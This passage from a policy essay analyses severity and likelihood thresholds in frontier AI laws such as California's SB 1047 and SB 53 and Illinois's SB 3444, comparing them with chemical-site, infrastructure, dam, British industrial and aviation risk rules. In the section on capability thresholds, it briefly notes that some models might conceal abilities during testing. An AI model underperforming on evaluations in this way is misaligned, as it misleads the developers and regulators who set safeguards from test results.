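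California legislators debated the same choice in 2024 when they considered SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that the governor later vetoed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the bill would have required developers to have a safety protocol before training a model. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm, and developers could not have released a model that did pose such a risk. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, without specifying a number, or in some cases at least $500 million of damage.

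The bill provided for fines of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million, the first fine could have reached $10 million, and a company would not spend $100 million on the precaution in the example to avoid that. The bill's stronger remedy was a court order against the company, including one to shut the model down if there was harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The committee also anticipated judgment-proof companies, and its version directed courts to look past corporate structures that a developer had set up to avoid liability unreasonably.

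In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) objected to enforcement before harm occurs. The company wrote that AI safety was too young a field for the state to prescribe good practice, and that officials might be wrong about what prevents catastrophes. It cited its own safety policy, in which staff had found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic wanted the bill to concentrate on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Under its proposal, developers would have to publish a plan but could decide what went into it. If a catastrophe followed, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

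That would have turned the severity figure mainly into a compensation trigger, used after a catastrophe to decide when the special rule about plans applied. Before any harm, the state could have acted only against a missing or unimplemented plan, a false statement about a plan, or an "imminent" catastrophic risk. Anthropic's 2026 federal draft also used the word "imminent".

Developers did understand their models better than any Californian agency, which supports Anthropic's argument. But the argument is weak on ability to pay, because the letter contained no proposal for a catastrophe that cost more than the developer was worth. In the example, that kind of deterrence gives the company a reason to spend only $50 million a year on a $500 million problem. The committee thought a ban limited to unreasonable risks of mass casualties or massive damage was "the bare minimum that Californians should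 expect".

The August amendments brought SB 1047 considerably closer to Anthropic's position. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, explains the changes. The state could now seek civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent risk. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", made the quality of a developer's plan relevant to whether it had taken such care, and removed the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. But a court could still order a developer to stop a violation that threatened irreparable injury.

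In a second letter, dated 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It was still concerned about court orders issued before any harm had occurred and about the role of auditors. It also warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could publish very weak plans and face only public disapproval.

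After the veto, SB 53 adopted much of the limited enforcement that Anthropic had proposed in July 2024. But it left out the clause that Anthropic had offered as the substitute for stronger enforcement before harm, which would have tied liability for a catastrophe to the quality of the plan. Californian law now has neither that clause nor the stronger enforcement.

### The same figure as a shield

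In February 2026 an Illinois senator introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which used a severity threshold to remove liability. The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by the model that would be a crime if a person had committed it. The developer would not be liable if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had met some publication conditions. New York's 2025 text had used the same casualty and damage figures for its ban on deployment.

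Those conditions were light. The developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report summarising its risk assessments. The bill set no standard for how safe the model had to be. The developer could skip both documents if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or by giving a US federal agency access to its models for testing.

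OpenAI supported the bill. According to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), the company argued that such bills reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, and that the country needed a common framework in place of inconsistent state rules. The second reason supports uniform rules, but these could just as well keep liability as remove it.

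Economists have made a better case for some kind of shield. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that courts make mistakes, that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity, and that companies that comply with safety standards should sometimes be immune from lawsuits. They assume that the state has based those standards on information it gathered about how risky companies are. SB 3444 would have shielded companies that wrote their own standards. Shavell (2012) rejects a shield even for companies that comply with proper regulation, because a court investigating one accident can examine many more aspects of a company's conduct than a regulator can feasibly check.

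Critics focused on how little the bill required of companies in return for protection from liability. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, quotes Anthropic calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that intention and recklessness are unusual tests for companies doing highly dangerous things, and that intention would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because companies would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events by meeting a very weak requirement.

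Economic reasoning supports the critics, most clearly for harms just above the threshold. Under the shield, the company in the example would owe $900 million if it negligently caused $900 million of damage, but nothing if it caused $1.1 billion, although it could easily pay. Liability gives the company a strong incentive to prevent harms between $1 billion and its $50 billion of assets, and the shield would have removed that incentive. For a $500 billion catastrophe, the incentive is already too weak, and the shield would have removed it entirely. To qualify for the shield, a developer in court would also have wanted to show that its model had hurt at least a hundred people, while the victims argued for a lower count.

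OpenAI changed its position in May. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the liability provision. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to common safety rules, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on liability for agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 instead.

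SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May without having passed either chamber, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026). SB 315 became law in July. It requires outside audits of large developers, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes this requirement as the first of its kind. Victims cannot sue under the new law, but they can still sue for negligence or over a defective product, according to the Legal Examiner's *Illinois New AI Law Starts January 2027*. Illinois therefore kept ordinary liability for harm of every size and added duties to plan against the largest harms.

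## Counting harm after an event and forecasting it beforehand

A developer that must plan against very large harms has to work out which possible harms are large enough to meet the threshold. After an accident, officials can compare the threshold with the actual victims and damage, and the law usually has rules for counting them. A developer planning ahead has to estimate the harm from an imagined event, and the estimate depends on its assumptions about that event.

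### Rules for counting

Even a death toll depends on a rule for which deaths to count. If a worker burned in the explosion at the Illinois chemical plant dies six weeks later, the toll could be twelve or thirteen. American air-accident rules would exclude that death because they count only people who die within 30 days. Under the same rules, an injury is serious if it meets any one of several criteria, such as a hospital stay of more than 48 hours that begins within a week of the injury. These cut-offs are arbitrary at the edges, but two investigators with the same records will get the same number.

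The European Union's chemical-safety directive has similar rules for harms that are harder to count. Member states must report an accident that makes people leave an area or stay indoors for more than two hours, if the number of people multiplied by the hours is at least 500. If the gas cloud had kept 300 neighbours indoors for three hours, the total would have been 900, and the accident would have been reportable even if nobody had died. The threshold for loss of water, electricity, gas or telephone service is 1,000, calculated the same way. An accident must also be reported if it does lasting damage to at least half a hectare of legally protected habitat or ten hectares of ordinary countryside, including farmland.

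Counts of past harm can still disagree. The text of the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives 40 deaths and 155 injuries in chemical accidents from 2019 to 2022, but the yearly figures in its chart add up to 24 deaths and 96 injuries. The Commission does not explain the discrepancies, though someone could resolve them by checking the accident files.

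Losses from cybercrime are much harder to count, even afterwards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) relies on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. The larger estimate also includes what companies spend on defence, which would not count as property damage under California's SB 53. A severity threshold applies to the damage from one incident, not the world's annual total, so the problem is smaller than these figures suggest. Even so, a stolen customer database may be harder to value than a burnt-out waterworks.

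Better counting rules would not help much before an event. If an analyst had to forecast the deaths from an attack on the Illinois plant, the wind direction they assumed would determine whether the forecast fell above or below California's casualty threshold. A rule could narrow that choice, for example by requiring the worst case or the most likely one, but SB 53's only guidance is the word "foreseeable".

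SB 53 does not define "serious injury". This would matter a good deal after an attack, when the developer has to decide whether to report a catastrophe. It matters little when a developer is assessing a possible attack, because nobody can forecast how many victims would stay in hospital for one night and how many for three.

### Tonnes before the accident, casualties after it

The European directive, usually known as Seveso III after the Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976, also imposes duties on chemical sites before any accident, and these duties do not depend on its casualty figures. The directive defines a major accident, without using a number, as an event such as a large emission, fire or explosion that leads to "serious danger to human health or the environment".

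The European Union sets these thresholds by weight in an annex of dangerous substances. A site becomes "lower-tier" when it holds 10 tonnes of chlorine and "upper-tier" at 25 tonnes. For one form of potassium nitrate, a fertiliser ingredient, the thresholds are 1,250 and 5,000 tonnes. Every operator that reaches the lower threshold must tell the authorities what it holds, write and carry out a policy for preventing major accidents, and take "all necessary measures" to prevent them. It must also be able to prove at any time that it has taken those measures.

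An upper-tier operator must also write a safety report, and the operator of a new site must submit it before construction or operation begins. The report has to identify possible accidents and show that the operator has taken the necessary measures against them. The directive therefore requires forecasts, but tonnage determines which operators must make them. An operator that forecasts only three deaths in its worst accident must still write the report. National authorities do use forecasts when deciding whether to excuse a site from having an emergency plan for the surrounding area. The Commission found that they most often granted this exemption because they expected an accident's effects to stay within the site or to pose no risk to health and the environment.

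Tonnage is a good proxy for possible harm, and it can be measured in advance. An operator knows how much chlorine it has, an inspector can check, and the amount doesn't depend on the wind, as the harm from a release would. An operator that cuts its stock to get below the limit also makes the site less dangerous.

Its main weakness is that 25 tonnes of chlorine beside a school have the same legal effect as 25 tonnes in an empty valley. The directive partly addresses this. Authorities must identify sites so close together that an accident at one could set off another, and the Commission can propose removing from the list a substance that could not in practice cause a major accident. If a site holds several substances with the same kind of hazard, the operator adds up each one's fraction of its threshold quantity, so two toxic gases, each at 60% of its lower-tier quantity, come to 120% and bring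 the site within the directive. SB 53 has no such rule for combining its casualty and damage thresholds.

A proxy like this covers many sites that will never have a serious accident. The Commission counted 11,059 sites in 2022 and 62 major accidents in the four years from 2019, or roughly one accident a year for every 700 sites. It takes the low number of accidents as evidence that the directive works, which may be right, but the figures include no comparison with similar sites outside the directive, and some reports from those years were still unpublished.

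Authorities in nine countries also stopped operations at 67 sites during the same four years because safety measures were seriously deficient. To decide this, they had to examine the state of each site, which they could do before any accident and without predicting a death toll.

Even after an accident, reporting depends mainly on tests other than the directive's casualty figures. An accident is reportable if it involves at least 5% of the upper-tier quantity of a substance, so a leak of 1.25 tonnes of chlorine must be reported to the European Commission even if it hurts nobody. Quantity was among the most common grounds for reporting in 2019–2022, along with property damage and the lessons an accident offered.

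European legislators based the prevention duties on tonnes of chemicals, although they already had a set of casualty and damage figures. The most likely reason is that an operator can weigh its chemicals before an accident, when the number of victims is still unknown.

### An American list that relied on forecasts

American officials tried forecasting the harm directly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began compiling a database of the country's vital infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. In 2007 Congress required a shorter list of the systems and assets whose loss would cause "national or regional catastrophic effects".

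DHS divided the list into two levels. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, describes how DHS decided what belonged in each. For Level 1, the more serious, DHS always used forecasts, with thresholds that a senior official had set to capture losses on the scale of the 2001 attacks or Hurricane Katrina. For Level 2, it at first used proxies such as the number of people in an office building, a transit system's daily riders or a water utility's customers.

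In 2009 DHS replaced the Level 2 proxies with forecasts too, because nobody could say whether a transit system with a given number of riders mattered more than a water utility with the same number of customers. The list of Level 2 facilities had also kept changing from year to year, while Level 1 stayed fairly stable. The proxies were therefore less reliable than the forecasts, at least for comparing industries.

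Under the new system, a state official who wanted a facility on the list had to write a realistic scenario for its loss. The forecast harm had to pass at least two of four thresholds, which covered deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation and damage to national security. The threshold figures are not public, but the rules for counting harm are, and they are more precise than California's.

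| | Deaths | Injuries | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU accident reporting | Any death | Six people on site, or one outside, in hospital for at least 24 hours | At least €2 million of damage on site, or €500,000 outside |
| US infrastructure list | Immediate deaths only | Excluded | Direct and indirect costs in the first year |
| California SB 53 | Deaths, with no time limit | "Serious injury", undefined | Property damage, excluding lost equity value |

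Legislators can write counting rules for events that have not happened. The American rules counted only permanent residents as evacuated, not commuters or tourists. But the rules only defined what a state official had to include in a forecast, and the official still had to estimate the number.

DHS never finalised the list for 2010. The 2011 list had fewer than 2,000 entries, down from more than 3,000 in 2009, and the energy industry's share had dropped from 18.3% to 2.7%. Part of the fall came from a new format that let DHS enter several linked facilities as one item, but it did not reflect a similar fall in the country's dependence on energy.

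DHS then added exceptions. A single infected animal could start an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, but the forecasts for individual farms and food plants did not account for this, so DHS wrote special criteria that more than doubled the number of entries for food and agriculture. The collapse of the financial system would kill few people immediately and force no mass evacuations, so DHS let a large enough economic loss qualify by itself. It also let states nominate a facility that had received a specific and credible threat, whatever the forecast. Each exception was sensible, but together they weakened the common standard that forecasts were meant to provide.

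GAO also found that DHS had never validated its method. FEMA used the number of listed assets when it allocated security grants, which gave state officials some reason to write alarming scenarios. GAO calculated that changing the number of Level 2 assets by two per city would alter the relative risk scores of 5 of the 31 cities that received a particular grant in 2012.

### Why cyberattacks did not fit the list

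DHS commissioned the outside review that GAO had recommended, but doubts about the list persisted. By 2022 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, was running it. For *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), GAO interviewed 12 CISA officials and 10 representatives of infrastructure industries and similar bodies. Nine of the officials and all 10 representatives questioned whether the list was relevant or useful. The samples were small, and GAO had not designed them to be representative.

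Their main complaint was that the thresholds did not reflect cyberattacks. An attacker can break into many organisations within a short time, and CISA officials told GAO that the loss of each one might fall below the thresholds while the total was nationally significant. State officials had to imagine the loss of one facility, or of one group of linked facilities, so they had no obvious way to count such an attack. The forecasts could also leave out dependencies. Water-industry officials pointed out that a listed hospital might have to evacuate if a hurricane cut off an unlisted water system.

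States were also losing interest. From 2017, no more than 14 of the 56 states and territories sent new information in any one year. The Congressional Research Service reports that some said they lacked the expertise to model complex systems and estimate the consequences of a failure. Few state offices could do work like that of NISAC, the federal government's specialist modelling centre. *Analysis for National Priorities* describes how NISAC estimated effects on public health and costs that spread from one industry to another.

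For cyber risk, federal officials have mostly used other tests. Under a 2013 presidential order, DHS keeps a separate list of organisations where a cyber incident "could reasonably result in catastrophic regional or national effects". DHS's *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk (“Section 9 Report”) Summary* (2018) repeats this definition without any figure for deaths or dollars. In 2024 CISA proposed a rule on reporting cyber incidents that would cover many organisations because of their number of employees or their revenue. CISA used size as a proxy for harm, arguing that attackers were more likely to choose large organisations and would do more damage there.

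The American experience is an imperfect warning for the AI laws. State officials had to imagine an attack on one facility, whereas an AI developer can consider all the facilities its model might attack, although SB 53's single-incident requirement limits how much of that damage the developer can add together. Large developers also have more technical expertise than most state security offices. But while states could gain grant money from a high forecast, developers have an incentive to forecast low, because they have to assess, plan for and disclose any harm they forecast above the threshold.

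### Assuming that the dam fails

Dam safety is a more encouraging case for forecasts. American regulators generally sort dams into three hazard classes by what would happen if they failed. A dam is in the high class if failure would probably kill at least one person, in the middle class if deaths are unlikely but the flood could do substantial economic or environmental damage, and in the low class if the losses would fall mainly on the owner.

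The engineer assigns the class by assuming the dam fails and estimating only the effects. The dam's condition does not affect the class, so even a sound new dam is high-hazard if it sits above a town. Separate inspections assess the chance of failure. Owners of high-hazard dams usually face stricter design standards, more frequent inspections and a duty to prepare an emergency plan.

This works because the forecast is fairly easy. The dam and the valley don't move, and engineers can calculate how far the water would spread. The threshold of one death also helps, because an engineer who finds occupied houses in the path of the flood can usually conclude that it is met. To decide whether the flood would kill more than fifty people, the engineer would also need to know the depth of the water, the time of day and the length of the warning.

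AI evaluators can borrow part of this method by testing what a model could do with its safeguards switched off, as if thieves had stolen it. The result does not depend on the developer's confidence in its safeguards. Otherwise, a developer could easily keep the estimated risk below the threshold by expressing high confidence in them. But evaluators have no equivalent of the terrain below a dam, which determines where the water goes. The harm a stolen model does depends on who has it and which targets they choose. A dam's class can change when people build houses below it, but a model's surroundings change much faster, as users connect it to new tools and defenders repair the weaknesses it could have used.

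### Three tests for a frontier model

SB 53 uses training compute and revenue as a proxy to determine which developers have duties. Its severity threshold determines which risks those developers must look for, which requires them to forecast harm. Each large developer must also set its own capability thresholds as a second proxy, and these determine when it applies stronger safeguards.

Compute, or computing power, has some of tonnage's advantages. The developer can estimate it before training begins, and an auditor could check it from records. It is also roughly related to danger, since larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) note in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the Californian threshold counts later fine-tuning as well as initial training, so a developer can't stay below it by moving work to a later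 stage.

However, compute is much less closely connected to harm than the quantity of a chemical is. Chlorine itself poisons people, and the European Union sets a separate quantity for each substance it names. Developers use compute to make a model, much as a factory uses electricity to make chlorine, and better training methods can produce a more dangerous model with less compute. Singer and Phillips-Robins give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its latest models in October 2025 fell below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or talk out of their safety rules than comparable American models. A model that is easy to misuse poses a different danger from one that is highly capable, but it can still contribute to serious harm.

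Missing a dangerous model is also worse than covering a harmless one. Almost none of SB 53 applies to a dangerous model below the compute threshold, whereas the developer of a harmless model above it only does some unnecessary paperwork. This is a reason to set a compute threshold low, as the Seveso quantities are, and rely on later tests to identify the dangerous models.

Revenue is a weaker proxy for harm. A small company can publish a model that anyone can download, and its sales don't measure what the model can do. CISA had a better reason to use revenue in its proposed rule, because it was counting the possible victims of an attack, and an attack on a large company may well do more damage. In SB 53, the revenue threshold makes more sense as a measure of which companies can afford to comply. It spares small developers the cost of a full framework, but it also exempts risky small developers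 from most of the duties.

Once a developer has duties, it can use the severity threshold to guide its search for possible harms. The threshold works best for harms far above or far below the figure. If a model could help someone make and release a pathogen that spreads between people, forecasts might range from thousands to millions of deaths, but the developer can conclude that the threshold of fifty is relevant without choosing between them. Cyberattacks are harder to judge because many plausible ones would cause between $100 million and $10 billion of damage, so whether a forecast exceeds the damage threshold depends on its assumptions.

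Anterola and colleagues show how many assumptions such a forecast needs. They multiply the number of attacks, the share that succeed and the harm from each success, once with the model and once without it. The difference between the two results is their estimate of the model's added harm. For cyber risk, they could base the total existing damage on outside research. But they had to choose other important values themselves, including how attacks divide between kinds of attacker and how much harm depends on who has access to the model, and they present these values as illustrations. For biological risk, they found too little evidence to propose any number.

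### Capability thresholds

Capability thresholds have a great advantage over compute thresholds because they measure the model itself. Evaluators can run the tests before release, and a good test closely resembles the dangerous activity. Anterola and colleagues use a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they consider the best public measure of this kind of ability, though success in a simulation is not a direct estimate of success against real companies. Some models might also conceal abilities during a test, which would lead the developer to set its safeguards too low.

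The companies disagree on what a threshold should measure. In the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depended on whether a model helped attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold depended on what the model could do, such as carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had no cyber threshold, although the company still tested for cyber capabilities.

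Google DeepMind's wording is closer to the Californian definition, but someone again has to forecast the harm before the threshold can be applied. OpenAI's wording is easier to test, but it doesn't connect the tested ability with fifty casualties or $1 billion. A company that wanted a threshold both testable and tied to the Californian definition would need to publish an argument for why a model below its capability threshold was unlikely to cause harm above the statutory one.

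Few companies had anything like that argument in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words like "severe" without a measurable condition, so readers couldn't tell whether the word applied from five casualties or five thousand. The scores cover only what companies had written down, and some may have been more careful in practice. SB 53 had also not yet taken effect.

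Anterola and colleagues stopped trying to forecast harm when they considered AI that automates AI research. Such AI could make many other risks worse, but it leads to no particular kind of accident whose victims one could estimate. They propose measuring how fast AI has been improving, establishing the normal trend and checking whether a new model departs from it. This proxy does not measure injury directly, but outsiders can measure it, and Anterola and colleagues found that it fitted the language of all three companies.

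Seveso III has a public table of quantities of dangerous substances that inspectors can check, but it describes a major accident only in words. SB 53 defines the size of the harm in numbers and lets developers choose which model abilities and test results call for stronger safeguards. Apart from its compute threshold, which affects only who has duties, SB 53 contains no number that anyone could check by examining a model.

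A legislature could come closer to the European arrangement by publishing a table of tested abilities, such as completing a particular simulated attack without help, and the safeguards each one requires. Officials could use the fifty-person figure as a guide when writing the table, and developers would not have to forecast a death toll to know their duties. The table would be hard to keep current, because nearly every new model next year may pass a test that only the most dangerous models pass this year. The European Union's quantities for chlorine do not become outdated in this way, since chlorine's toxicity does not change. For biological risk, officials would also have to choose a level of ability using evidence that Anterola and colleagues considered too thin to support a number.

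## Adding likelihood to severity

A law can apply a severity threshold after an accident without a test of likelihood. Before an accident, the threshold alone excludes very little, because almost any activity could conceivably kill more than fifty people. For example, a model that plans delivery routes might send a petrol tanker into a crowded tunnel, where it catches fire. A law that counted every such possibility would cover every model. If the law left developers to ignore the far-fetched ones, they would be applying an unwritten test of likelihood.

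### Expected harm and the chance of crossing a line

There are two standard ways to bring likelihood in. *Expected harm* is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, summed over the ways it could happen. If a hazard could cause harms *h₁, h₂, …* with yearly probabilities *p₁, p₂, …*, the expected harm per year is

*E[H] = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …*

The *exceedance probability* is the probability, usually per year, that harm will be larger than a given level *x*. If only one of the harms can happen in a year, it is the sum of the probabilities of those above that level:

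*P(H > x) = Σ pᵢ, counting only the harms with hᵢ > x*

A severity threshold combined with a likelihood test uses only the probability that harm *H* exceeds a single value *x*, written *P(H > x)*. A harm just above *x* adds as much to this probability as an equally likely harm a thousand times larger. Expected harm also depends on the size of the harms, because it is the area under the whole curve of *P(H > x)*, *E[H] = ∫₀^∞ P(H > x) dx*.

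The two measures can rank risks in opposite orders. For example, one model might have a 10% chance each year of causing an accident that kills 40 people, while another has a 0.1% chance of causing one that kills 1,000.

| | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Chance per year of more than 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty-death risk | 10% | 4 | 0 |
| Thousand-death risk | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% |

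California's casualty threshold excludes the forty-death risk however likely it is, but includes the thousand-death risk if the chance is large enough to be "material". In that case, the law requires a plan for the thousand-death risk, even though its expected deaths are a quarter of those from the forty-death risk.

There are good reasons to accept this. At $10 million for each death, a developer worth $5 billion could pay for the forty-death accident but not the thousand-death one. The smaller accident is also likely to happen within ten years (the chance of at least one is about 65%), after which insurers, courts and regulators can respond. The larger one has only a 1% chance of happening in that time, so someone has to plan for it before it has ever happened.

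Some regulators also think deaths matter more when they happen in the same accident. Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes guidance on the reports that chemical sites must write. This guidance, *COMAH Safety Reports*, repeats a policy that judgments about costly precautions should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". A disaster can overwhelm hospitals and emergency crews in a way that scattered accidents do not.

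But ranking the thousand-death risk higher on this ground alone means treating each of its deaths as more than four times as important as each death in the smaller accident, which is hard to justify to the families of the forty. The ordering makes more sense as a division of labour, with other laws covering smaller and more frequent accidents, but it is a bad guide for a developer deciding where to spend its safety budget.

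### What a lower threshold adds

Lowering a severity threshold brings in more events, and how many more depends on how quickly events become rarer as they get worse. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied 10,878 attacks since 1968 that had killed or injured someone. Among the 547 attacks with at least twelve deaths, they found that the probability of an attack with *x* deaths followed a power law, falling in proportion to *x*^-2.38. The probability of at least *x* deaths therefore fell in proportion to *x*^-1.38.

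On that curve, lowering a threshold from 100 deaths to 50 multiplies the number of attacks above it by 2^1.38, or about 2.6. New York's legislators similarly lowered their casualty threshold from 100 people to just over 50. Their threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The curve fitted to deaths and injuries together is slightly steeper, so the factor would be about 2.8.

Lowering the threshold increases the number of deaths covered much less than the number of attacks covered. The average toll of the attacks above a threshold *x* is a fixed multiple of *x*, so the total deaths in those attacks are proportional to *x* times *x*^-1.38, or *x*^-0.38. Halving the threshold therefore adds only about 30% to the deaths covered. The newly included attacks are all smaller than those already covered, so if each attack costs the same to investigate or report, lowering the threshold gives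 diminishing returns.

These factors are uncertain, even for terrorism. Clauset and Wiegel (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, give the exponent for deaths as 2.4, plus or minus 0.2, so halving the threshold would multiply the number of attacks that meet it by 2.3 to 3. They also report that the power law still holds when attacks are separated by weapon or by the target country's level of development, but not by region or tactic. An attack that an AI model carries out on its own would be a new tactic, and nobody has the data to fit a curve to such attacks.

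A prevention law also covers risks rather than events, so New York's lower threshold may bring in few models that the higher one would have missed. A model that could help someone kill sixty people could usually help them kill two hundred. The lower threshold mainly raises the estimated chance that harm will exceed it, which matters only if the law also sets a minimum probability for the risks it covers.

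Clauset and colleagues found that a single curve fits both ordinary and major attacks. For terrorism at least, the data contain no natural point at which catastrophes begin, so legislators have to choose one.

### Fifty deaths, once in 5,000 years

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* attaches a likelihood to almost the same number of deaths as California's threshold. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on a decision about a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that, after improvements, it was just tolerable.

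HSE derived the criterion from an *FN-curve*, an exceedance curve that plots how often accidents kill *N* or more people against *N*. At one in 1,000 a year, the thousand-death risk is five times the limit for 50 or more deaths. That limit does not directly apply to the forty-death risk, but HSE refers to methods for extending it to other death tolls. A simple one keeps the number of deaths multiplied by the frequency constant, which gives a limit of one in 4,000 a year for 40 or more deaths. The forty-death risk is 400 times that limit. With this method, fifty deaths is one point on a sloping line, so an operator could not avoid the criterion by showing that its worst accident would kill only forty people.

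HSE also limits the risk to each individual. For members of the public, it regards a yearly chance of death above one in 10,000 as unacceptable. If the forty possible victims were the same forty neighbours of a plant every year, each would face a risk a thousand times that limit. The limit would rarely help with frontier AI, because the possible victims are usually spread across a whole population. Four expected deaths a year among about 330 million Americans gives each person a yearly risk of roughly one in 80 million, and HSE treats anything below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

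A British operator whose risk is below the limit must still reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, and HSE expects the operator to adopt recognised good practice whatever the numbers are. SB 53 sets no maximum risk. Its figure is instead a minimum that a risk must reach before the duties begin.

The British limit is weaker in practice than it looks. HSE calls its criteria guidelines and warns that this limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. According to later estimates, about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* nevertheless describes a policy of not enforcing improvements when the only concern is the number of people who might die together. Under this policy, operators should make cheap improvements voluntarily, and larger ones may have to wait until the plant wears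 out. The policy is hard to reconcile with HSE's statement that judgments about precautions should take such deaths into account.

HSE is stricter about new houses near an existing plant. It generally advises against a significant development if a resident's risk of death would exceed ten in a million a year, because refusing permission costs little compared with altering a plant that already has homes around it. The same reasoning supports a stricter limit for an unreleased model than for one that millions of people already use.

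### One in a billion flight hours

Aircraft regulators set a different maximum probability for each level of severity. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sorts the possible failures of an aircraft's systems into classes by severity, and failures in more serious classes must be rarer.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
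|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure comes from dividing a total accident rate among possible failures. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the aim was less than one accident from system failures in every 10 million flight hours. If 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft, each failure's share is one in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years has about a 9% chance of ever experiencing a particular catastrophic failure.

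Nobody could confirm such a number by testing, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The FAA therefore generally regards a purely numerical analysis as insufficient evidence, and it also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. For some equipment, such as emergency exits and lighting, it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of a probability, because evacuations vary too much for engineers to calculate the probability of the failures that matter in one. This is a useful precedent for AI risks whose probability nobody can estimate.

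The system depends on engineers putting each failure in the right class. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS could push the nose down. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The system allows a major failure to be about 10,000 times as frequent as a catastrophic one, and to result from a single fault. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings activated it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

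American investigators later found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the many cockpit alarms that a failed sensor could also set off. A more accurate estimate of how often the sensor failed would not have corrected that mistake. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor, however reliable. Congress changed the certification law in 2020, and the FAA guidance now puts more emphasis on clearly documenting how systems fail and how quickly pilots respond.

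An AI developer could make a similar mistake by assuming that somebody will notice and stop an attack early. If it therefore concluded that an attack could kill at most thirty people, the risk would be outside SB 53's definition, and the Act would not require the developer to consider how likely the attack was. Such an error matters less under the FAA's classes, because a failure in a lower class still has a limit on its probability.

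### The worst case and what replaced it

Environmental law has dealt with unlikely disasters in words rather than numbers. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. President Carter ordered the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body, to write binding regulations under the Act. Under these regulations, an agency that could not obtain important information but went ahead anyway had to publish a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

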